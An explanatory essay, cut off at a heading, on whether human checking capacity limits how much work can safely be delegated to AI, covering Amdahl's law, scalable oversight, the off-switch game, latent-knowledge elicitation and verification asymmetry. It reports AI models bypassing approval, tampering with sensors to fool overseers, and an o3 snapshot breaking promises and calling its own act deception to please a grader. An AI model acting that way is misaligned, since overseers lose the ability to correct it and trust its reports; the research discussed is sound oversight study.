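# Is Human Oversight a Bottleneck When AI Is Highly Capable? How the Capacity to Check Limits Delegation

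## What does it mean to call human checking a bottleneck?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to understand, judge, correct or stop what an AI system does. One part of oversight is checking, or verification, which means finding out whether finished work is correct and is what somebody wanted. A bottleneck is the stage of a process that limits the output of the whole. People who call human checking a bottleneck mean that the amount of work a company or government can safely hand to AI is limited by how much its people can check, and that a more capable AI does not by itself raise that amount.

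The question is now practical because AI systems do long pieces of work alone. As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that plan, write and run programs, and correct themselves over many steps) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its regularly updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, Claude Opus 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But at 50% reliability an agent working at its limit fails about half the time, so someone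 has to check which of its results are usable.

### One task in four stages

Suppose an online shop loses sales because card payments sometimes fail for temporary reasons, such as a busy server at the bank. The shop's payments manager delegates the problem to an AI agent. Delegation means handing a task to an AI system and letting it decide how to do it.

The manager first states the goal, which is to retry a failed payment up to three times within an hour. That sentence is the specification, the written statement of what the work must do. The manager's intent is everything they want, including what they did not say or had not yet considered.

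The agent then reads the shop's code, finds where payments fail, writes a change and runs some tests, all without being told how. Anthropic describes its own engineering similarly, saying that people give Claude a goal and no longer need to supply the method. The agent submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code that must be reviewed before it is added.

An engineer then checks the work by reading the pull request, rerunning the tests and perhaps trying a few failing payments on a copy of the system. How long this takes varies enormously with the kind of task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists "verifiability" among the features that should decide how people delegate. A mathematical proof is easy to check automatically, so it matters little who wrote it. Open-ended research is hard to check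 that way, so whoever delegates it needs either a worker they trust or a lot of expensive human labour.

Last, a person accepts responsibility by approving the change and answering for it if customers lose money. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from dividing up a job because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. They also want tighter control when nobody can undo the result, since a deleted database may be gone for good, whereas a bad email draft can be thrown away. Clicking "approve" takes a second, but the check that gives the approval meaning is slow. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approval without comprehension meaningless.

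### What a check can establish

The engineer who reviews the payment change might establish that it is correct, that it meets the specification, or that it matches the intent. A change can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Suppose the agent's code writes customers' full card numbers into a log that every employee can read. The manager's request did not mention logs, but any competent engineer would call this a fault, so the work is not correct. Now suppose the code has no such faults but tries each payment five times. It fails the specification, which allowed three. Finally, suppose the code makes three attempts, as requested. A customer's first payment fails, so they pay with a different card. Forty minutes later the system tries the first card again and succeeds, and the customer has been charged twice. The code met the specification, but the manager, who wanted to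 rescue lost sales, had never considered that a customer might pay with a second card.

Engineers drew part of this distinction long before AI agents existed. NASA's guidance on systems engineering separates verification (checking whether a product conforms to its requirements) from validation (checking whether it does what the customer intended). Engineers and technicians usually run verification tests in a controlled environment, while validation tests show how the product serves typical users under realistic conditions. Writers on AI tend to call both "verification", which can hide that a product may pass one and fail the other.

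Even a small request can leave the user's intent unclear. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, uses the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. A typical language model writes a program that keeps one copy of each number, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. Both programs are free of errors and fit the instruction, so testing the code against the instruction can't show which one is right. Somebody has to ask the user because, as Lahiri argues, only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

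Writing the specification in formal logic helps, but the specification can still be wrong. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated test found the flaw that the experts had missed, which is a point in favour of machine checking. But the test compared the specification with sample inputs and outputs, so it still depended on someone to supply correct examples.

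### Amdahl's law

The standard way to reason about a slow stage in a fast process comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl argued against building computers out of many processors working side by side in his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions computers then executed were housekeeping, mostly data management, and apparently had to be carried out one after another. Amdahl estimated that even if engineers trimmed the housekeeping, it would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. Effort spent on the parallel part was therefore wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

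Engineers now write the idea as a formula. Let *p* be the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and *s* the number of times faster that share becomes. Then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. If that function becomes infinitely fast, the whole program runs at most four times faster.

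Suppose the payment change used to take ten hours of people's time, two of them for checking. Checking is then 20% of the original time, so *p* is 0.8. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up everything else and the check still takes two hours.

| Speed of everything except checking | Other work | Checking | Total | Speedup of the whole | Checking as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
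| As before | 8 h | 2 h | 10 h | 1 | 20% |
| 2 times faster | 4 h | 2 h | 6 h | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 times faster | 0.8 h | 2 h | 2.8 h | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 0.08 h | 2 h | 2.08 h | 4.8 | 96% |
| Instantaneous | 0 h | 2 h | 2 h | 5 | 100% |

However fast the agent writes code, the whole task can go at most five times faster, because the check still takes two hours. Going from an agent that writes code ten times faster to one that writes it a hundred times faster would be a huge advance in AI, but it would save only about 43 minutes. Cutting the check from two hours to one would do far more, since it would raise the limit from five times to ten. If the agent's code is harder to follow than a colleague's and the check takes four hours, the limit drops to two and a half times.

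An engineer who reviews changes for eight hours a day, at two hours each, can check four. If agents produce forty changes a day, then by evening either thirty-six are still waiting or the engineer has started to skim.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with AI agents. The share of decisions on which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants takes the place of Amdahl's housekeeping. In this model, a better agent lowers the human effort per task, but a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort. Liang admits that much of this result follows from the model's assumptions that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that checking grows with the amount of output. The second assumption fails where a machine can do the checking, as it can with a formal proof or with code that has a good set of tests. Even then,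 the person still has to say what they want, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't help them state the question.

So we can use Amdahl's law to work out how much checking limits the overall speedup, but only if we already know what share of the work is checking and whether anything can make it faster. The disagreement over AI oversight is mostly about whether checking can be made faster.

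### Too little time, or too little understanding

An engineer with one working day to review forty pull requests lacks time, but could understand every one of them given two hours for each. Management researchers have long called this sort of limit the span of control, meaning the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues likewise ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A company that runs into the time limit can hire more reviewers, check only a sample, or buy tools that speed up reading.

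None of that helps when the reviewer cannot judge the work at all. The agent might also replace the shop's fraud detection with a method built on mathematics the engineer has never studied. Another week with the code would not help the engineer judge whether the method is safe, and neither would nine more engineers with the same training. The line between the two limits is blurred. Strictly speaking, an engineer who could learn the mathematics in two years lacks only time, but a shop won't wait that long for a code review.

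Which limit comes first matters because the remedies differ. Bodkin and colleagues expect it to be time, because they think the volume of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term that first referred to a shortage of time for checking. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work would be how happy the user was after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. The user can tell a clean office from a dirty one, but the robot learns from a great many attempts, and nobody can spend a few hours on each. Its designers therefore have to use signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there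 is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone may learn to push the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed making good use of a limited "oversight budget" by combining a few thorough human judgements with many of the easier signals, and having the robot learn when those signals are a good guide.

Six years later, the emphasis had moved to the limits of human understanding. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the problem both to the high cost of having people evaluate an AI system often and to the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour, such as summaries of whole books and intricate computer code.

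### The two positions

One side holds that human checking capacity limits what people can safely delegate, and would do so even if the machine knew nearly everything. Work is good or bad relative to what some person wants, and that person may not have worked it out yet, so the machine has nothing to look up. Someone also has to answer for the result. The business-school researchers Catalini, Hui and Wu have built an economic model on the idea that AI makes work easy to produce but not to judge. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that they regard using AI to check AI as a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. This side can also cite Anthropic, a company at the front of the field, which says that human code review has become a bottleneck there.

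The other side starts from the same mismatch but holds that AI can check AI. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that AI keeps taking on harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same, and he proposes using AI to help people evaluate. An AI checker, meaning an AI system that reviews, criticises or scores the work of another, does not get tired, and engineers can run as many copies as they can pay for. Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer look for bugs and security flaws in proposed code changes before they are merged. People might still set goals and look into cases where checkers disagree, but their reading speed would no longer limit how much work gets checked. Those who take this view don't treat the two hours in the payment example as fixed, because they expect AI to get better at checking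 as it gets better at other tasks.

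## Why might a nearly all-knowing machine still need people to judge its actions?

People who expect AI to take over checking are counting on it to keep improving, so a fair way to test the opposite view is to assume unlimited improvement. *Alignment as Translation*, an essay on AI and human values, does this by supposing that computing power and information become free. Software would then have a model of the world detailed down to microscopic scale, could answer any query about it, and would make nearly perfect predictions. This would not require general intelligence, since special-purpose programs with enough data would approach the same limit.

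In the payment example, such a machine would catch almost everything the engineer was looking for, including that the log exposes card numbers and that some customers pay with a second card. It could also predict what the manager will say when the first complaint arrives. If people still have to judge the machine's work, the reason can't be that it has its facts wrong.

The argument that they do still have to judge it consists of four claims, which people often run together:

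1. A machine can know what people want without acting on it.
2. People often haven't finished deciding what they want until they see results.
3. People need evidence that the machine is trustworthy, and its own word is not enough.
4. Some decisions are people's to make, even if the machine would decide better.

The claims require very different amounts of human work. Someone who accepts only the last claim could set the shop's goals once a year and never read its code.

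### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A machine can know what people want without trying to give it to them, just as a good fraudster understands exactly what the victim hopes for. What the machine does with that knowledge depends on what its training has made it pursue. If it had a perfect model of the payments manager, it could use that model to rescue lost sales or to write reports that the manager would never question.

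One old proposal tries to avoid this problem by building an "oracle", a machine with no goals that answers questions and leaves all the acting to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early essay on AI risk, replied that an oracle needs goals too. To answer a hard question, a system has to choose what information to gather, how to reason about it, and which of many possible answers to give. Those choices require goals, and if the goals are slightly wrong, a very powerful system will produce results far from what people wanted. Yudkowsky's example is an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easily answered questions.

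Even an oracle that works as planned may not weigh the consequences of its answers as the questioner would. If a shop owner asked how to stop card payments from failing, the oracle could truthfully answer that the shop should stop taking cards. To reliably warn people about whatever they would mind losing, an oracle would need to share their values in full, and Yudkowsky argues that building one would be as hard as building a machine that people could safely allow to act alone. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were more willing to take the idea seriously in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), but after reviewing various methods of controlling an oracle, they concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

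Yudkowsky also asked why an oracle would need human questioners if it knew what questions they should ask. This raises a problem for anyone who hopes to stay safe by having a person ask the questions. That person mostly slows down an oracle that is good enough to trust, and may be unable to tell when it isn't.

It is hard to deny that a machine could know a great deal and still act badly, but this establishes only a possibility. Developers now train language models directly to follow instructions, and the oracle debate provides no evidence of how often that training fails. Still, the possibility means that people should not treat a machine's high scores on tests of knowledge as evidence of what it will do.

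### Intent that forms during the work

*Agents can't check their own work*, an essay about AI tools, compares two ways of building a screen for an app. In the older one, a designer spends days working out how each button behaves and what happens in unusual cases, then hands detailed drawings to an engineer. Anyone can check the result against the drawings, and if the designer missed something, the engineer will probably run into it. In the newer one, somebody types a loose description and an agent returns a working screen within minutes. The agent has made dozens of choices that nobody specified, and there are no drawings to check them against.

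According to the essay, people used to decide what they wanted while they did the work. Someone building a financial model in a spreadsheet, for example, had to face their own assumptions cell by cell. When an agent does the work, the user receives a finished product before deciding what it should be. More time for checking doesn't help, because the user has nothing to check the product against.

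A person may not have formed a preference yet, unlike the user in Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list, who knew which list they wanted but hadn't said so. Suppose the payment agent could retry a failed card at three in the morning, when the bank's server has little traffic but a text message from the bank may wake the customer. If the manager has never thought about this, even a machine that could read the manager's mind would not learn whether to retry the card then.

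The essay relies on experience and argument, with no measurements, and it probably makes the old way of working sound better than it was, since plenty of people finished a spreadsheet without examining their assumptions. It recommends only that people question the finished work, for example by asking what happens to revenue if twice as many customers leave, and says agents work too fast for people to inspect every line. An agent could help by listing the choices it made and asking about the few that matter. So the fact that intent forms late is a good reason to talk to the machine during the work, but a much weaker reason to read all of its output.

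A nearly all-knowing machine could skip the conversation and work out what the manager would decide after thinking it over, but only if the manager would reach the same view about night-time retries however the question came up. Suppose instead that the manager would approve after seeing a chart of rescued sales, but refuse after reading an email from a customer woken at three. The machine could predict both reactions perfectly, and there would still be no fact about which one the manager "really" wants. If the machine chose what to show first, it would be making the decision itself. Most choices in a payment system surely depend less on presentation than this one, but choices about what a company is for, or how a city should grow, may well depend on it just as much.

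### Predicting the verdict instead of asking for it

The best reply to the case for human judges generalises this idea. A manager reading a proposal, or a committee arguing about one for a week, is a physical system, so a machine that predicts physical systems well enough can predict the verdict. It could then treat the predicted verdict as if it were real. If the prediction is right, holding the meeting would only delay the decision by a week. A more modest version of the idea appears in a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which argues that predictive models of human approval and disapproval can help to align an AI system's goals with people's.

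Asking a question is useful because the answer might teach you something. A machine that already knows the answer learns nothing by asking, and a simple game shows how quickly the value of asking disappears.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action while a person can switch it off. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The action would do the person some good or some harm, and the outcome is worth zero if the robot ends up switched off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the action is.

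Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7, and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a judge who never makes a mistake allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting for a perfectly rational judge is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

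At probability 0.99, though, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9. The perfect judge now adds 0.1, compared with 3 when the robot was unsure. If the time or wages spent on the check are worth more than 0.1, the person is better off without it.

Human judges make mistakes, which change the result. In the last column of the table, the judge is assumed to be wrong 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

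| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 0.7 the fallible judge still helps. At 0.99 the check does harm, because the judge blocks far more good actions than bad ones. If *p* is the chance that the action is good and *e* is the judge's error rate, then

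acting at once yields 20*p* − 10, and waiting yields 10(*p* − *e*).

Waiting is better exactly when the machine is more likely to be wrong than the judge is (1 − *p* > *e*). A machine that keeps improving will eventually err less often than any human judge.

That rule holds only when a bad action loses as much as a good one gains. Suppose a bad action loses 1,000, as it might if it deleted the shop's customer records. If the probability that the action is good is 0.99, acting at once yields −0.1 and waiting for the fallible judge yields 7.9. With this judge and this level of confidence, waiting is better than acting at once when a bad action would lose more than 110, which is eleven times what a good one gains. So even a judge who is wrong ten times as often as the machine can be worth consulting before a drastic action.

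Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. They also work out the trade-off for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is then

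Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*).

*π* is the probability that the person lets an action go ahead, and E[*π*′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term before the minus sign is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions closely follow what is good for them. The term after it is what the robot would expect to lose if the interruptions were random. A nearly all-knowing machine has very little uncertainty, *σ*², so the first term is close to zero.

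The formula allows for human error, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose to model a person whose error rate falls quickly as the stakes rise. On their curve, a judge who errs 10% of the time when 10 is at stake would err about once in 3.5 billion cases when 100 is at stake. That fits a person who is careless about small decisions, but not the engineer who can't follow the mathematics of a new fraud detector and won't understand it any better just because the shop's survival depends on it.

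Designers could build a robot that is always unsure, so that it always asks, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### What the sums take for granted

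Every figure in the table is calculated from the robot's point of view, and depends on the robot having the right goal and sound probabilities. The argument so far that a good enough machine should stop asking therefore depends on those assumptions too.

The robot's good goal is an assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later study, keeps that assumption by defining the robot's objective as maximising the person's utility, meaning how much the person prefers each outcome. Suppose instead that training has taught the payment agent to maximise completed payments. By that measure, the change is worth +10 every time, whether or not customers pay twice. If the manager would block it in three cases out of ten, waiting for approval yields an average of 7 and acting without it yields 10, so the agent does best by bypassing the manager.

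A good goal also doesn't help much if the machine's probabilities are wrong. If a machine puts the chance of success at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7, it calculates that skipping the fallible judge gains 0.9. Skipping the judge actually loses 2, because acting yields 4 and waiting would have yielded 6.

A nearly all-knowing machine has sound probabilities by definition, but people can't look up whether their machine is one. If it reports a probability of 0.99, an overconfident machine would report that too. A machine with a different goal could also describe the right goal just as fluently. The game shows that a trustworthy and well-informed machine can do without the check, but a large part of the check's purpose is to find out whether a particular machine fits that description, which the game can't establish.

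The game makes two further simplifications. In the version that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis* restates, the person already knows what the action is worth to them, which people with half-formed intentions don't. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. A nearly all-knowing machine would have many other sources.

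People don't have to check every action to find out whether a machine is overconfident. If it reports a 0.99 chance that each action will turn out well and the true chance is 0.7, the chance that ten checked actions all turn out well is under 3%, so a small sample will usually expose gross overconfidence. Telling 0.99 from 0.98 would take hundreds of checks, but people still wouldn't have to check every action. The need for evidence therefore supports limited human checking, as long as people can see whether an action turned out well and the machine behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Researchers have found reasons to doubt both conditions.

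### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI system that guards a diamond. They meant the story as a caricature of a problem they expected with much more powerful systems.

The vault is full of sensors and machinery that no person knows how to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system uses it to search for actions whose predicted video people would judge to be good. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a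 diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

The people watching would approve of that video, so a machine that predicted their approval would be right even though the diamond was gone. Predicting people's verdicts reproduces the errors they make when they miss something. If the machine also searches for plans that win approval, it may find plans that succeed because people miss something.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think careful use of many sensors is sensible, but they don't want to depend on it, because sophisticated enough plans might defeat any set of sensors. They would prefer to use information the predictor already contains. It must contain information about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have forecast the footage that followed. They call this information latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the machine to report it.

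The obvious method is to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases, where they understand everything that happened, and hope that the reporter also answers honestly in cases they don't understand. But two quite different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

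The honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers to the training questions, because people got those questions right. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled, and nobody has correct answers to train on in those cases. Any mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so matches the data better than the honest reporter does.

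Someone who wants to do without human judges could revise their proposal so that the machine predicts what people would say if they had all its information, rather than what they would say from the video. Such a machine, a direct translator, would give the right verdict on the diamond, but people would need some way to tell that they had trained one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected to make significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why it is hard. It offered prizes for methods, received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC was still looking for a way to tell a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

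*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements of temperature, rain and wind, but nobody has measured sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature, but they can't check answers about sunshine. An AI that reports its own best estimate and one that reports what its evaluators would accept can therefore do equally well in training.

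The theorem shows only that honest training can't be guaranteed to work. It might still work most of the time, and the proof doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. What people can observe also changes. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers first inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and that Johann Galle then saw it through a telescope in 1846. Better instruments, including AI systems that help people check, can make more facts observable, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they care about.

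*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also cites encouraging earlier findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and that researchers can find traces of the truth in a model's internal activity without telling it which answers are true. It proposes training a model on judgements made under weaker and stronger oversight, then asking for the verdict of an ideal evaluator. If that worked, it would supply the better-informed verdict that the diamond's owner needs. But there is no ideal evaluator to check the model's verdicts against.

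### A model that learned to side with its grader

The diamond example is hypothetical, but researchers can now test whether a model does what its developers want or what scores well. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, an automated grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model may aim for what its developers intended or for whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, so researchers can't tell them apart from a spotless record.

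In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader would change its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each party rewards and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

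The researchers could have put the documents' claims in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. They also learned that they had to set two parties against each other. In an early trial, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that European Union law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. They therefore set the grader against the leadership, so that the model couldn't please both.

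Before relying on the method, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, each trained to please one party (the grader, the users or the leadership). It mostly identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests, perhaps because its training had not worked.

They then applied it to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In the most telling test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The effect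 of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

One record of the late model's reasoning shows the gap between knowing and acting. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, whether or not the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it stopped. It made the promise, described what it was about to do as deception, and used the tool. Højmark and colleagues picked this record because it is striking, so it illustrates the behaviour but does not show how common it is.

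The researchers also measured harmless style habits, such as whether the model uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew over the training run, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were merely better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tests and mixed in the other two.

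The result is limited to a single training run of one family of models, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short and simple. Training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and it sometimes failed to make a model recall the new belief. More capable models might recognise an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise act.

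o3 is an old model by now, but newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of that model's internal activity also detected unspoken awareness of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading.

This makes it hard to establish trust by sampling a model's actions. A model that follows the grader will do well on every action it expects people to check, so its record on those actions is weak evidence about the rest. People would need evidence about why the model behaves well, which they can't get by reading more of its output. The experiment provided some evidence of this kind, because a small team learned something important about a model by changing its beliefs, without reviewing all the code it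 had written. People still had to design the test and interpret the result, but the amount of judgement required did not grow with the amount of work the model did.

### Decisions that belong to people

The argument that some decisions are people's to make differs from the others because it would hold even if a machine were perfect. Suppose a pollster could predict every vote in every election. Hardly anyone would agree to cancel an election and swear in the predicted winner. Voters are entitled to make the choice themselves, even if someone else can predict it correctly.

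Similarly, the shop's owner may decide to stop retrying failed payments for a reason that everyone else finds silly. A machine could predict this decision, and even be right that it is a mistake, without gaining any authority to make it. Predictive accuracy can't settle who has the right to make which decisions, because that is a question of legitimacy. Even if we fully accept that people should decide certain things, it remains open whether they or a machine should check that the code does what they decided.

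## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Even if people must always judge some of a machine's work, the burden may be light, because many tasks take far less effort to check than to do. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but someone who has never solved one can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes. They confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

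The gap between factoring a number and checking the factors grows with the size of the number. Suppose you want to find two primes whose product is 8,051. If you try dividing by each prime in order, you succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83, and the other factor is 97. Confirming the product of 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication. An extra digit in the number you're factoring makes the multiplication slightly longer but roughly triples the range of divisors you may have to try.

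If all work were like this, a few people could check an enormous amount of AI output.

### P and NP

Computer scientists study this gap by sorting problems into classes. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, which a computer can check that quickly. For example, the number 83 is a witness that 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself.

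The University at Buffalo lecture notes *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory* give the example of a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The problem is to determine whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true. A combination that works counts as a witness because it is no longer than the formula and a computer can test it quickly. Finding one may mean trying all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* variables, unless there is a better method. With 60 variables, a computer that tried a billion combinations a second could need more than 36 years.

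Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. People often shorten this to "verification is easier than generation" and apply it to work in general.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to that step in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the slogan amounts to the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Even within NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short proof. One combination of values can show that a formula is satisfiable, but showing that it isn't requires ruling out every combination.

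Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since the program can just print "hello" and end. But no method can determine for every program whether it stops, so checking is impossible in general.

Several commenters on the post thought this comparison was unfair, because the checker has to deal with every possible program while the author can choose an easy one. One suggested multiplying two large primes as a better example. This easily produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that. The difficulty disappears if you also give them the two primes. So how hard work is to check depends partly on what evidence comes with it, and the person who delegates can ask for evidence.

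### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard to check, and harder to check. Building the code behind Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Someone can propose in seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them takes years.

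Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, beyond marking them right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts, so a fast and accurate check gives a model a lot to learn from. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

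As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, which leaves few hard-to-check ones for comparison. Mathematics offers better support, since its open problems are extremely hard to solve but a proof can be checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from a model that had worked on about 4,000 major open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions.

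If Wei is right, AI improves fastest at the work that needs the least human checking, and a growing share of the work left to people is hard to check. People can make some of that work easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets an engineer assess a program without reading it. In the payment example, a day spent writing tests might replace much of the two-hour review for each of the forty changes.

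The tests would cover only what the engineer thought of, though. Wei's Instagram example has the same weakness, because it is easy to check that the site works properly only in the parts users can see. Anyone can see that the photographs load, but few users could tell whether the site stores their passwords safely.

### Wentworth and Christiano

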